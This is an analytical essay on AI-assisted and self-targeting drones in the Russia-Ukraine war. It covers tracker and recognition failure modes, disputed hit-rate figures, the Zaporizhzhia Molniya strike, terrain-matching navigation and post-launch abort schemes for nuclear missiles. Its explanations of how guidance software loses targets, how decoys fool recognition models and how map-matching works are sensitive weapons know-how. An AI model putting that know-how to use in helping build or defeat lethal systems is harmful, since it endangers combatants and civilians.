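A simple tracker follows a tank, a bush or a shadow in the same way, as long as that patch of the image stands out from its surroundings. Object recognition is a separate task, in which software trained on labelled pictures marks anything in view that resembles a known class, such as a truck.

InternetUA's *Українська NORDA Dynamics показала систему оптичної навігації для БПЛА* (2026) describes products of both kinds from NORDA Dynamics, another Ukrainian company. With the basic version of its Underdog module, the operator finds the target by eye and places a marker on it. In November 2026 the company was preparing a version that highlights objects from nine classes while the drone still has a link. The operator can switch between them, and the system needs the pilot's approval before it attacks. NORDA says it trained the network mostly on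 real combat footage, with a small share of synthetic data.

Recognition generally requires a closer view than tracking does. Suppose a camera spreads 1,000 pixels over a 100-degree view, or 10 pixels per degree. A truck 6 m long, seen from the side, is about 34 pixels wide at 100 m and only 7 at 500 m. That may be enough to follow a dark spot on a pale road, but hardly enough to tell a truck from a tractor. NORDA says its updated system can track moving targets at up to 2 km in good weather. At that distance, the truck would be less than 2 pixels wide in the example camera's image, so NORDA's system would need a much narrower view or a much sharper camera. The company's chief executive told the Ukrainian outlet Oboronka that its guidance for fixed-wing drones locks on from considerably farther away than recognition models usually do.

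CSIS reports longer recognition distances than the example suggests, with an average of 1 km in combat, up from 300 m, and as much as 2 km in the best conditions. Cameras vary a great deal across the industry, so these figures don't necessarily apply to a cheap FPV drone.

The two methods also differ in how the pilot chooses a target. With a patch tracker, the pilot picks a particular object, and the software only works out how to reach it. When the software highlights objects for the pilot to approve, the pilot still makes the choice but may rely on the label instead of looking closely at a grainy picture.

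Some systems fall between the two. In the Reuters report *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (Hunder, 2025), a Ukrainian pilot with the call sign Mex says his system has its own memory of motorcycles, cars and other objects. He says that if he places the marker during the approach, from two or three kilometres away, the software adjusts it to the car. This is convenient when there is one car on an empty road, but if an army truck and a civilian van are side by side, the software could move the marker to the van while the pilot believes he has chosen the truck.

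You can't tell from a module's name how much the operator decides. UAS Vision's *$100 AI Upgrade Gives Ukrainian FPV Drones Last-Meter Accuracy in Heavy Jamming* lists three modes for TFL-1: manual tracking, AI targeting, and a neural-network mode tuned for armoured targets. In the attacks that The Fourth Law describes, the operator selects the target. A drone that recognises a class of object and attacks without anyone's approval is self-targeting, even if it shares much of its software with drones whose operators select the target.

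### How the software loses a target

*The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* (Institute for the Study of War, 2025) describes January 2024 footage of a failed strike by a Lancet-3, a Russian attack drone that can circle while its crew looks for a target. In the footage, the drone locks on to an armoured vehicle, then veers away at the last moment and hits a pile of debris.

The footage can't show what went wrong in the software, but drift, a common fault, would fit. A vehicle grows in the picture as the drone approaches, and its shape changes with the angle, so a tracker has to keep updating its stored patch. Each update can add a little background. After enough updates, the patch may contain more background than vehicle, and the drone follows the background. A debris pile with similar outlines could also have been the better match in one bad frame.

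Smoke causes a more abrupt failure because the target disappears and the software either drops the lock or jumps to the next best match. A tree or building in the way has the same effect. Two similar trucks in a convoy can confuse a tracker when one passes in front of the other. CSIS also lists fog, rain, snow and darkness, along with dense towns, where there are many more objects to mix up.

Moving targets are hard to hit even when the software keeps them in view. A drone chasing a truck from behind closes the distance slowly and has time to correct its course. If the truck is coming head-on, the distance closes so fast that the drone has little time to correct, and if the truck is crossing its path, the drone must constantly realign. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, who founded The Fourth Law, says in the Ukraine's Arms Monitor profile that in building drones to intercept other drones, controlling the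 aircraft is harder than detection and tracking, and it gets harder as speeds rise.

A patch tracker will fly into a decoy, such as an inflatable tank, only if the pilot has mistaken it for a real target, but recognition software can make that mistake itself. CSIS is inconsistent about how often this happens. It says AI can spot decoys and camouflage that deceive the human eye, but also that inflatable tanks and false artillery confuse recognition algorithms. Both could be true at different times, because a model trained on older decoys may not recognize newer ones. CSIS says this is why developers have to keep retraining the models on new combat data.

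Even a lock that holds doesn't guarantee a precise hit. Drone operators told CSIS to expect a "reasonable impact radius", meaning the drone will probably hit the tank or trench but not necessarily its weakest point. ZIR System, which makes another of these kits, claims a precision of about 90 cm.

A pilot who still has a link can see the tracking square slide off the truck and may be able to correct it. Nobody can do this once the link is lost, and the drone flies on towards whatever it is now tracking. This last stretch may take only half a minute, but a tracking error does the most harm then.

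### What the hit rates are worth

Frontline operators told CSIS that most missions with small, cheap FPV drones succeed only 10 to 15 percent of the time, and that even highly skilled pilots typically manage 30 to 50 percent. The study reports that autonomous navigation raises success from around 10–20 percent to around 70–80 percent, and many later articles repeat versions of that comparison. CSIS says that several interviewees from different Ukrainian military organisations and companies agreed on the figures. The figures are therefore a shared estimate among people who know the subject, some of whom sell the product, rather than the results of a trial.

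The CSIS study describes strikes as three to four times more likely to succeed, but a rise from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent is an improvement of between 3.5 and 8 times. CSIS also reports that units need one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine. This may be the same estimate in another form rather than new evidence, since a 12 percent success rate means about eight drones per hit and a 75 percent rate means about 1.3.

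*Two Ukrainian companies launch mass production of autonomous drones* (Hubina, 2025) summarises a press release from The Fourth Law that reports a two- to fourfold gain in effectiveness. The newsletter profile repeats that range and gives a combat hit rate of around 80 percent for the company's own drone. Resilience Media, a defence-technology news site, quotes the firm's claim of "more than doubling mission success rates" and notes that the firm doesn't disclose what percentage of missions normally succeed.

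| Who supplies the figure | Success without guidance | Success with guidance | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Frontline operators, in CSIS | 10–15% for most missions, 30–50% for skilled pilots | Not given | Not given |
| Military and company interviewees, in CSIS | 10–20% | 70–80% | 3.5 to 8 times, by arithmetic |
| The Fourth Law, in Ukraine's Arms Monitor | Not given; 20–40%, by arithmetic | About 80% | 2 to 4 times |
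| The Fourth Law, in Resilience Media | Not disclosed | Not disclosed | More than 2 times |

If the company's two claims describe the same drones, its customers were hitting their targets 20 to 40 percent of the time without the module. That is well above the rate CSIS heard for most missions and close to the range for skilled pilots. The module may have gone to better crews first, or the company may measure success differently.

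Honest reports could give different success rates for the same attacks, depending on which drones they count. Suppose a unit launches 100 drones. Jamming, faults and missed turns bring down 40 before their pilots can lock on to anything, and 48 of the 60 that do lock on hit their targets. The guidance has worked for 80 percent of the drones that locked on, but only 48 percent of those launched have hit. A manufacturer would naturally quote the first figure, while a commander would care about the second. Neither figure measures damage, because a drone can hit a tank without disabling it.

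Jajcay's records of his FPV team's sorties allow a rough check of the CSIS figures. Jamming and other radio interference brought down at least 37 percent of the sorties. If terminal guidance had turned every one of those losses into a hit, the team's success rate would have risen by about 37 percentage points. The smallest rise consistent with the CSIS figures is 50 points. A gain that large is possible, since the records cover only one team in one sector and guidance can also correct pilot error and carry a drone past the radio horizon, but jamming alone is unlikely to explain it.

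The reports also lack a control group. Operators told CSIS that missions flown by skilled pilots hit about three times as often as most missions do. A brigade that gave its new modules to its best crews could therefore report a threefold improvement even if the modules did nothing. Better cameras could also raise the hit rate, because fitting a module sometimes means replacing an analogue camera with a digital one. But crews may save guided drones for targets they couldn't otherwise reach, which would make the guidance look worse than it is.

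Mex told Reuters about a strike on such a target, what appeared to be a Russian tank 20 km away. "Without the additional guidance, we simply could not hit it," he said. His account is good evidence that the system made a difference on that flight, at least in the pilot's judgement, but it can't show how often the system fails. The phrase "what appeared to be" also points to the difficulty of confirming strikes, since the pilot loses video when the link drops before impact. Unless a second drone is watching, pilots can't see the outcome of the flights on which terminal guidance matters most. A company's reported success rate therefore depends on whether it excludes unconfirmed strikes, counts them as hits or counts them as misses.

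A fair test would be simple. The same crews could fly the same drones, tossing a coin before each flight to decide whether to use the guidance, while a second drone filmed the result. None of the figures in the table comes from such a test.

The module probably helps. Pilots say it does, and Velhan says an initially sceptical front-line unit placed an order after a demonstration. It could plausibly double an average crew's success rate, since so many attacks fail in the last few hundred metres. A hit rate of 70 to 80 percent across all drones launched is much harder to believe without better records.

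### The sceptics, and what has happened since

In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War found that neither Russia nor Ukraine had used drones with AI or machine learning at scale, and called promises of an immediate revolution premature. Some of its best evidence came from a Ukrainian manufacturer who had been testing machine vision for almost two years and had reason to favor it. He called the technology "raw" and said it worked "mediocrely" on the small drones used at the front.

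He said that terminal guidance normally worked on longer-range fixed-wing drones, but that crews struggled to bring quadcopters close enough to a Russian target to use it. He also complained that the drones had trouble homing in on moving targets and that FPV cameras couldn't recognise targets at 500 m. Another Ukrainian executive had said in 2024 that Russia was placing its jammers along the front line instead of beside the targets, which made it hard to stay connected to a drone after launch. Both armies turned to fibre-optic drones in the meantime, and a Ukrainian company commander said that his side was concentrating on those.

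The institute and the vendors disagree partly because of how the institute defines its terms. It used "AI" mainly for drones that can identify and select targets by themselves, and treated terminal guidance as a narrower use of machine learning. By that definition, every drone in Ukraine could have terminal guidance and the revolution would still not have arrived. The complaint about 500 m is also compatible with TFL-1's takeover distance, because the pilot can identify the truck and the software then only has to follow it.

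The June 2025 assessment is out of date on numbers. According to CSIS, Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about half a percent of a total of nearly two million. In September 2025, The Fourth Law and Vyriy, a large Ukrainian drone maker, announced mass production of an FPV drone with TFL-1 built in. That November, Reuters reported that Ukraine had rolled out dozens of guidance systems, some of them in thousands of drones. 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026) reports that another large producer, TAF Industries, had official approval for a model with TFL-1 by July 2026.

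The newest figures date from December 2026, when The Fourth Law merged with its sister company Odd Systems, a maker of drone cameras. Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Companies The Fourth Law and Odd Systems Join Forces* (2026) reports that the two firms' cameras and autonomy modules are on hundreds of thousands of combat drones from more than 200 manufacturers. More than 70 military units use the autonomy systems, compared with more than 30 in the earlier newsletter profile.

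The larger number includes ordinary and thermal cameras as well as guidance modules, so it also counts drones that have one of the firms' cameras but no guidance. Molloy's study for the Australian Army Research Centre puts Ukraine's output at 4.5 million FPV drones a year by 2025, and the National Security and Defense Council of Ukraine's *Results of Ukraine's Defense Industry in 2025* (2026) claims capacity for more than eight million a year. Even half a million modules, accumulated since the firms started in 2023, would equal only about a ninth of the 2025 output. Other companies' systems would add to that, but nobody has published a total.

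Azhnyuk predicted in September 2025 that most front-line drones would have this kind of autonomy within six to nine months, or by about June 2026. That doesn't seem to have happened. Resilience Media (2026) reports that a speaker at a closed event run by Azhnyuk's two companies said automated terminal guidance on even half of the drones Ukraine buys would transform the battlefield. He probably wouldn't have said that if most drones already had it. Supply is one obstacle. The merging firms said that demand exceeded what they could make, and described their dependence on Chinese components as critical.

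Evidence about performance has grown more slowly than the number of drones. The 2026 figures are counts of drones and units, so they show that the army wants the technology but not how often it works. In late 2025, people in the industry were still telling Reuters that the software often needed improvement and that results depended on battlefield conditions.

If many manufacturers use the same guidance module, one hidden flaw or malicious update could affect all their drones. Ukraine's universal ground station carries the same risk. CSIS describes makers who keep software separate from the airframe so they can update it quickly, and encrypt it to stop Russia from copying it. This encryption offers little protection against an intruder with access to the developer's systems. None of these reports describes such an intrusion.

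Companies are working to remove the pilot's role. NORDA plans to combine its recognition and terminal guidance with navigation that doesn't need GPS, and expects to fly fully autonomous strike missions in early 2027. Azhnyuk's missed forecast is a reason to treat that date with caution.

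## Wreckage and strike reports: drones with no link to an operator

Ukrainian officials believe Russia is already flying drone strike missions without a remote pilot. Their main evidence comes from the city of Zaporizhzhia, where a small drone exploded beside a petrol station on 6 July 2026. It killed Tetiana Bubynets, a 19-year-old student, and two men, Oleksii Svirin and Roman Karpii.

### The strike in Zaporizhzhia

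The fullest account is Kramer's (2026) New York Times investigation, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. The drone was a Molniya, which looks like a model aeroplane. According to the Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and forensic team Kramer cites, its operators programmed it to fly to a particular petrol station, and once it was close, its software chose the exact target, most likely the propane tanks. It crashed into a wall before reaching them and exploded while Bubynets was running away. The Insider reports that it had failed to get round a building near the station.

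If this account is right, the three people died because the drone steered badly and because someone in the Russian military had picked a civilian petrol station as its target, not because the software mistook them for targets. A human pilot with the same orders might have killed them too, or killed more people by reaching the tanks. But with a link to the drone, a pilot who saw people running could have turned it away.

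Local air defence officials say Russia has aimed these drones at petrol station pumps and tanks and at military recruitment centres. Kramer writes that it is unclear why Russia chose these targets. Kateryna Bondar, the CSIS analyst, told him that this would be the first documented case of a Russian self-targeting drone killing civilians. Earlier cases could have gone unnoticed, since a drone with no link produces no radio traffic, and investigators need a fairly intact wreck to tell it from an ordinary drone.

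### What each finding supports

*NYT* (2026), a summary by the Russian news site Meduza, lists the grounds for calling the drones autonomous, some of which are much stronger than others.

| Finding | Who vouches for it | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| No antennas | Ukrainian investigators | The drone had no radio link | Whether software chose the target |
| No radio signals from a group of about six drones | Ukrainian officials | Nobody was watching live video by radio | Whether software chose the target |
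| An Nvidia Jetson Orin computer | Ukrainian officials, New York Times photographs and Nvidia | The drone could analyse pictures on board | Which program it ran |
| Stored images of the terrain | Ukrainian officials | The drone could navigate by camera | Whether it flew to a fixed point or looked for a target |
| Readable code listing types of target | Ukrainian officials | The software could recognise objects such as propane tanks | How well it did so, and what it picked on this flight |

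A fibre-optic drone also flies without radio antennas or signals, and Russia has tested fibre on the Molniya. But a spool of more than a kilogram would be hard to miss in an intact wreck, and none of these accounts mentions one. Even without a fibre link, a drone with no antenna isn't necessarily self-targeting, because a Geran flying to stored coordinates doesn't need an operator link either.

The computer is the only finding that anyone outside Ukraine has confirmed. Officials showed reporters the debris of two unexploded drones, the reporters photographed the modules inside, and Nvidia identified them as its own. The company says it doesn't sell this model in Russia but that resellers offer it widely. Bondar called the module "the best proof" that Russia was experimenting with autonomous AI. It is weaker proof that a drone chose its own target, because the same kind of computer can be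 used for terminal guidance to a target chosen by a human. The Insider reports that Ukrainian military intelligence also found a Jetson Orin in a Russian cruise missile.

The code would be better proof. Ukrainian officials say the computer's memory was unencrypted, so they could read which types of object the software was trained to recognise and attack. A drone that recognises propane tanks as targets and has no link to an operator by definition selects its own targets, so the case for autonomy needs both the code and the missing antennas. However, only Ukrainian officials have described the code, and they have an interest in presenting Russian weapons as reckless. Outside researchers could check the claim quickly if Ukraine gave them a copy.

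Meduza points out that the fatal drone's wreckage doesn't appear in the New York Times article. The two wrecks that reporters saw came from other drones, so the claim that the one at the petrol station was of the same type relies on the Ukrainian forensic team's assessment. Their conclusion is reasonable, because similar wrecks, with a camera and a small computer but no antenna, had turned up before 6 July, and Ukraine says the tests in Zaporizhzhia began in May.

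Serhii Beskrestnov, the Ukrainian radio specialist, gave more technical detail in an interview the day after the strike, published as The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russia adding AI to Molniya drones, Shahed integration next* (2026). He said the new Molniyas had no control channel or satellite navigation and usually ran YOLOv5, a freely available neural network that locates and labels objects in images. He also said Russia was using AI on Molniyas "on all fronts", which goes far beyond the experiment Kramer's sources describe. He said 30,000 Molniyas were shot down every month, but that figure includes ordinary ones, and he didn't say how many had the software.

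The Molniya probably wasn't the first Russian drone of this kind. Bondar (2026), in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, describes an earlier drone, the V2U, which appeared in combat to select targets independently and use visual markings to coordinate with others in its group. Beskrestnov thinks the Molniya's system looks very similar. However, at least one V2U carried a mesh modem, so a drone that chooses its own targets may still be able to receive an order to stop.

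An operator can't reach the antenna-free Molniya after launch. Beskrestnov gives its range as 50 to 60 km. At an assumed 100 km/h, a 50 km flight would leave it unreachable for half an hour. He also says Ukrainian electronic warfare "can't do anything" against it. The drone has no radio link to take over and uses no satellite signal that an outsider could fake. An outsider could only fool its camera or tamper with its stored data before launch.

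### Finding the way by camera

A drone without satellite navigation can work out its position by comparing the ground below with stored images. Before launch, its operators load images of the terrain along the route, tagged with coordinates. In flight, the drone's computer finds the part of those images that best matches the camera's photo of the ground, uses its coordinates as the drone's position, and corrects the course.

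A standard way to score the fit is the correlation between the two pictures:

$$C = \frac{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)(b_i-\bar b)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (a_i-\bar a)^2 \, \sum_i (b_i-\bar b)^2}}$$

Here aᵢ is the brightness of one pixel in the camera's picture, bᵢ is the brightness of the matching pixel in a candidate piece of the stored image, and ā and b̄ are their averages. A perfect fit scores 1 and unrelated pictures score about 0. Subtracting the averages keeps a darker day from spoiling the match. The computer calculates C for many candidate positions and picks the one with the highest score. This fails over open water, where one patch looks much like the next.

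Between matches, the drone relies on inertial navigation, which adds up the drone's measured movements and becomes less accurate with distance. If the error grows by 1 percent of the distance flown, the drone could be 10 km off after 1,000 km. A match every 50 km would keep the error to about 500 m. The computer would also have 400 times less ground to search for each match, because the search area would be 20 times smaller in both length and width.

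Russia's version is called Susanin. On 23 September 2026, a Russian war correspondent mentioned its use on Gerans. Four days later, Militarnyi's *Russian Forces Begin Using New Geran-5 Version With Autonomous Optical Navigation* (2026) relayed a monitoring channel's report of a similar system on the jet-powered Geran-5, and noted that no Ukrainian official had confirmed it. Ukrainian military intelligence examined the hardware and published its own description on 5 October. According to The New Voice of Ukraine's *Russian Geran-4 and Geran-5 gain terrain-matching navigation* (2026), it found Susanin on an upgraded Geran-4, alongside satellite and inertial navigation, and a similar system on a new version of the Geran-5. Beskrestnov said that ordinary images from Google were good enough for basic orientation.

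*Geran-5 K5-K and Russia's Bet on Susanin Jamming-Resistant Navigation* (Kryzhanivska, 2026) summarizes Russian channels' accounts of how Susanin is used. Over cities, the system looks for straight lines and sharp contrasts, and over plains it looks for roads, power lines and riverbeds. Shadows make matching difficult over hills. Planners schedule no corrections over water, steppe or desert, except at the edges where the first landmarks appear. If the drone can't find a match at one checkpoint, it flies on to the next by inertial navigation. Russian sources claim accuracy within a few metres, but nobody else has confirmed this.

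Fog, heavy rain and darkness weaken the system, as do floods, felled forests and new buildings that make the stored images out of date. Kryzhanivska describes it as mainly a daytime tool. But in *Russia's newer Geran attack drones already carry cameras that read the ground*, Stanovych (2026) reports a Ukrainian presidential adviser's warning that mass night attacks by camera-guided drones could force Ukraine to consider switching off lights, starting with roads and highways. A lit motorway stands out clearly at night. The adviser also says that Russia is studying how to steer by the Earth's magnetic field.

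Beskrestnov says that electronic warfare doesn't affect a drone flying by terrain images. That is true of the image matching, but jamming can still hinder a drone that also uses satellite data to narrow the area its computer must search. Without that data, a drone that has drifted a long way has more trouble working out where it is. Terrain matching also makes spoofing less effective, at least if the drone trusts its camera over a false satellite position.

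Map-matching doesn't choose a target or prevent an operator from controlling the drone. The Geran-5 version that Kryzhanivska describes also carries a mesh modem, so an operator could in principle redirect the drone or call off its attack while it is within range of a relay.

### Kyiv on 2 December 2026

Russia attacked Kyiv with 29 jet-powered drones on 2 December. Beskrestnov, by then an adviser to Ukraine's president, wrote that day that the capital had two electronic warfare "domes", one against drones that navigate by satellite and the other against drones flown by radio. As a result, he wrote, "Kyiv is being shelled practically 'at random'" by drones using their own guidance, as translated in UNITED24 Media's *Why Ukraine's Electronic Warfare Defenses Can't Stop Autonomous Shahed Drones*.

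If the claim is true, successful jamming can make the remaining attacks less discriminate. He cited "the events of the day" as evidence. The New Voice of Ukraine's *Jamming forces Russian drones to attack Kyiv chaotically* (2026) reports nine people dead and 47 injured, while UNITED24 Media reports 49 injured. The drones damaged the National Opera House, the German Embassy, four blocks of flats, a school or college and 37 vehicles.

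A list of damaged buildings can't show that the strikes were random. It leaves out the drones' intended targets and the drones that air defences shot down, whose falling wreckage can also damage buildings. One explosion can damage several buildings, and the reports place the opera house and the embassy in the same part of the historic centre. Russia could also have aimed at the centre.

The claim also fits poorly with what Russian sources say about Susanin. A drone that finds its position to within a few metres by matching images, then flies to a stored point, isn't striking at random. Either the drones over Kyiv used some other system, such as recognition software that attacks whatever resembles a target, or Susanin works much worse over a city in December than its promoters claim. Russia attacked throughout the day, when a camera has light to work with, but the strike near the opera came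 at about 4 pm, around sunset.

Beskrestnov's account of the drones' programming doesn't settle this. He said that a Shahed that loses remote guidance normally searches for a target until it runs out of fuel, but that Russia used a different algorithm on 2 December. The normal behaviour he described would be alarming in itself, because cutting the link would start a search that nobody could call off.

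A first check would be to compare the strikes with what chance would produce. Suppose that military sites, power stations and other likely targets cover 2 percent of Kyiv, and that all 29 drones got through. If the drones fell at random, fewer than one on average would hit such a site, and the chance of three or more hits would be about one in fifty. A handful of hits on power stations would therefore be good evidence that the drones did not fall "at random". No hits on likely targets would prove little, because drones aimed at apartment buildings would produce the same result.

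Investigators would learn more by measuring how far from its intended target each drone hit. They could get the targets from routes stored in recovered computers, at least where Russia has left the memory unencrypted, as it reportedly did in Zaporizhzhia. They could then compare drones of the same model that flew while a jammer was on with those that flew while it was off for repair. If drones missed by much more under jamming, and more of them hit homes, Beskrestnov would be right about the effect. Comparing Kyiv with a city that has no dome would be less reliable, since Russia may send different drones to different targets there.

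His statement also treats two effects of jamming as one. Jamming can make a satellite-guided drone miss and come down on the wrong street. It can also lead Russia to send drones with a different kind of guidance, which may be less accurate. Ukraine could reduce the first effect by placing jammers so that drones go off course before they reach the city, but the second would remain for as long as jamming works.

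Even then, less accurate strikes don't necessarily kill more people. Without jamming, the drones might have hit a crowded building or a power station that keeps hospitals running. Beskrestnov wasn't arguing against jamming. He added that Ukraine makes its own electronic warfare equipment but has to import effective missiles to shoot these drones down, and he has an interest in arguing for more of those missiles.

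### Ukraine's own tests

Ukraine has also tried drones with no operator link. Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled 'Terminator' drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026) summarises an interview that Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, gave to New Scientist. He said that in 2024 a Ukrainian unit sent ten quadcopters to the front near Bakhmut and Chasiv Yar in what he called "Terminator Mode". He said of a drone in this mode that "everything it sees will be killed". Glavnoe.in.ua adds that the quadcopters flew three to five kilometres to a designated section of the front and then began searching for targets. They had no video link or other connection.

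Drones with human pilots went to look at the area afterwards. According to him, they found "a couple of soldiers, one truck".

This is thin evidence for what may be the first deliberate killing of people by self-targeting drones. Kokhanovskyy told New Scientist that he wasn't there. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) notes that Kyiv hasn't confirmed the test and that such strikes leave few operator logs or video feeds to check. The piloted drones showed the result but not the attacks, and on an active front, artillery or another unit's drones could have hit the same truck.

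Kokhanovskyy also has a product to sell. Small Wars Journal reports that he wants Ukraine to relax its rules on autonomous targeting and is building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptor drones, which for now needs a human only at the last step. But his story isn't especially flattering to his product, since ten drones accounted for about three targets and he didn't explain what happened to the rest. AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers* says that his company hasn't repeated the trial. One academic who spoke to New Scientist took the episode as a sign that keeping humans in the loop is militarily more effective. But the legal restrictions could explain the lack of a second trial just as well as poor results could.

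The test plausibly took place. The software existed, and it would be strangely risky for a manufacturer to invent an attack that may have broken his own country's rules. We don't know how well the drones worked or whether they attacked anything they shouldn't have, and nobody would have seen a drone approach a farmer or a surrendering soldier in that section of the front.

Mykhailo Fedorov, Ukraine's defence minister until shortly before Kramer's article appeared, told The New York Times in an interview late that July that Ukraine had tested an entirely autonomous system. Meduza reports that the current tests are in Russian-occupied Crimea and that the software there selects targets independently. No deaths had been reported. Fedorov's statement is stronger evidence that the tests exist than Kokhanovskyy's is for his own trial, because a minister would know about such a programme and had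 little to gain from admitting to it. It doesn't show what the drones attacked or how often they chose the right target.

The tests don't necessarily break Ukraine's rules. Tom's Hardware describes a ban on fully autonomous final-stage targeting of humans, which would still allow drones that search for radars or parked aircraft. Small Wars Journal describes a ban on any use of AI in the final stage of an interception. This second account is hard to believe, because Fedorov had publicly praised interceptors that recognise and home in on a Shahed on their own once an operator has picked it.

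The Hornet, a drone that Ukraine uses against Russian forces, is a poor example of full autonomy. Experts cited by InternetUA say this AI-enabled drone has helped Ukraine hit Russian targets on their way to the front, at longer range and with better accuracy. That could be true even if an operator chose every target.

### Are self-targeting drones more discriminating?

Some experts Kramer cites argue that armies should one day be required to put AI in their weapons. Unlike an artillery shell or an unguided bomb, a drone with a camera can check what is in front of it before striking, even if it sometimes gets this wrong.

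The share of civilian vehicles among a drone's targets depends on the traffic as well as on the accuracy of its recognition software. Suppose the software correctly identifies 95 percent of military trucks and mistakes 5 percent of civilian trucks for military ones. On a road well behind the front, 100 of 1,000 trucks are military. If a drone met each truck in turn, the software would mark 95 military trucks and 45 civilian ones for attack, so about a third of its targets would be civilian. If unaimed shells fell on the same traffic, about nine in ten of the trucks they hit would be civilian. On a road at the front where 990 of the 1,000 trucks are military, fewer than one in a thousand of the software's targets would be civilian.

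We can see a flaw in the argument using the same numbers. A careful commander wouldn't shell the first road, but might send self-targeting drones there because they seem precise. The drones would then kill civilians whom no shell would have hit. It is often fairer to compare the drones with whatever the army would otherwise have done, which might be to send a piloted drone or not to attack. The 95 and 5 percent are only for illustration, and nobody has published error rates for any of these systems in combat. Vadym Kushnikov, a drone expert at the Kharkiv Aviation Institute, told Kramer that the Zaporizhzhia drone had been trained in virtual reality, where trucks and tanks may look tidier than they do in a war.

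Recognising an object is also different from knowing whether it is a legitimate target. A propane tank at a civilian petrol station looks like any other propane tank. If the Ukrainian account of the code is right, better software would have let the Molniya hit the tanks it was sent to destroy. Kokhanovskyy's drones don't seem to have discriminated at all within their search area. A human pilot can tell more from context, though a pilot can also attack civilians on purpose.

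The International Red Cross and human rights groups oppose AI weapons that have no human in the loop. As Kramer summarises their view, such weapons leave robots to interpret international law when determining which targets are legitimate. Better accuracy wouldn't answer this objection, because it concerns who makes the judgement. The best reply from critics of this view is that a person makes that judgement at launch, by choosing the area and which types of target the drone can attack. This is fairly convincing for a drone that looks for radars on an airfield for two minutes, but much less so for one that flies for half an hour to a city, since the people near the target may have changed completely by the time it arrives.

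Soldiers can't call back a self-targeting drone without a link, just as they can't call back an artillery shell. Unlike a shell, the drone can observe its target before it strikes. But a shell usually lands within a minute or two, while the drone can fly for much longer, so its owners have far more time to discover a mistake they can't correct.

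## Theory: the value of a stop command against the risk of seizure

A drone with no link can't receive false commands from an outsider, but its operators also can't order it to stop. Nuclear planners argued about this trade-off long before such drones existed.

### Always and never

The usual name for this problem is the "always/never dilemma", a term War on the Rocks credits to the political scientist Peter Feaver. Feaver (2017), in *On the Authority to Order the Use of Nuclear Weapons*, told the US Senate that a nuclear arsenal must meet two demands. The weapons must always be usable when a legitimate leader orders it, because an enemy who thought a surprise attack could disable them would have a reason to strike first. They must also never go off by accident or on unauthorized orders.

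Measures that help with one demand can make the other harder to meet. If a government lets lower commanders fire nuclear weapons on their own authority, an enemy can't paralyse the arsenal by killing the leadership, but one of those commanders may fire in confusion. In an essay on nuclear command, Arceneaux argues that delegating this power early in a crisis endangers stability. Launching a drone with no link is a similar delegation, since the commander has to settle everything in advance.

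For a drone, "never" covers both attacks caused by an outsider and attacks that the owners or their software start by mistake. Cutting the link helps with "always" and reduces the danger from outsiders, but it increases the danger from mistakes.

Feaver also describes a "paradox of control", in which tighter restrictions from senior leaders give subordinates more reason to find workarounds that the leaders may not know about. A drone crew whose attacks kept failing because of an unreliable stop feature would have the same reason to disconnect it.

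### A stop command for nuclear missiles

Since the 1960s, the United States has put coded locks on many of its nuclear weapons, but these locks cannot stop a missile after launch. Sherman Frankel, a physicist at the University of Pennsylvania, wanted a control that could. He wrote about it in *Post-Launch Missile Control Could Prevent Accidental War* (1988) and gave the details in *Aborting Unauthorized Launches of Nuclear-armed Ballistic Missiles through Postlaunch Destruction* (1990). In the second paper, Frankel pointed out that safety officers could already destroy test missiles by radio, while no American missile carrying a nuclear warhead had such a feature. Yet a 1971 agreement with the Soviet Union required each side to make every effort to destroy or disarm a missile launched by accident.

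In Frankel's scheme, sensors would detect the launch and alert a control centre. Officials with the authority to order a launch would decide whether this one was genuine. If it wasn't, a satellite would relay a destruct code to the missile, and the threatened country would learn where to look to confirm the explosion. Frankel calculated that a 12-watt transmitter in high orbit would be strong enough.

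The main objection predates his article. Allen and Levin (2024) take it from Eric Schlosser's book *Command and Control* in their paper *Disabling a Nuclear Weapon in Midflight*. General Thomas Power, an early head of the US Strategic Air Command, said that a recall or self-destruct mechanism would let knowledgeable enemy agents "dud" the weapon. His command feared that the Soviets might find a way to blow up all the missiles in flight.

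Frankel had a convincing answer to the risk that an enemy would guess the code. It would be a random 32-bit number, one of about 4.3 billion possibilities. If the missile accepted no more than 100 attempts, an enemy's chance of success would be

$$\frac{100}{2^{32}} \approx \frac{1}{43{,}000{,}000}$$

An enemy would do better to steal the code, and his answers to theft were less complete. He proposed dividing codes between separate sites so that no single theft would yield a usable one. He also admitted that storing many codes in one place raises the risk of compromising a large part of the arsenal. Power worried about people with inside knowledge, and longer codes don't protect against them.

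Frankel's last safeguard was a second code that would permanently switch off the missile's destruct receiver. Leaders would keep the receiver on in peacetime and in a crisis, when a mistaken launch was the greater danger, and send the second code once they had irrevocably decided to attack. A drone could likewise stay reachable for most of its flight and ignore the radio only near the target, where jammers are strongest.

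Allen, a retired Marine general, and Levin, who runs a technology company, want the Pentagon to revisit the idea. They argue that modern encryption can secure a one-way link to the missile, with keys loaded just before launch. They say that in 2024 the United States still had no way to recall or disarm a missile in flight.

An enemy who stole the code for Frankel's destruct channel could destroy missiles but not aim them at Washington, but an outsider who seizes a drone's control link may be able to aim the drone. An army could keep much of the benefit of a link at less risk by giving its drones a channel that accepts only an order to stop.

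### Damage grows until someone can intervene

*Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk* (Scharre, 2016), a report for the Center for a New American Security, bases the case for keeping people in contact with a weapon on what happens after a mistake, so the case doesn't depend on people making fewer mistakes than software. Scharre defines a weapon's "damage potential" as the damage it could do, once it starts to fail, before a human operator can correct it. Damage potential depends on how dangerous the weapon's task is, how fast it attacks, how much ammunition it carries, how far it can go and how long the operator takes to intervene.

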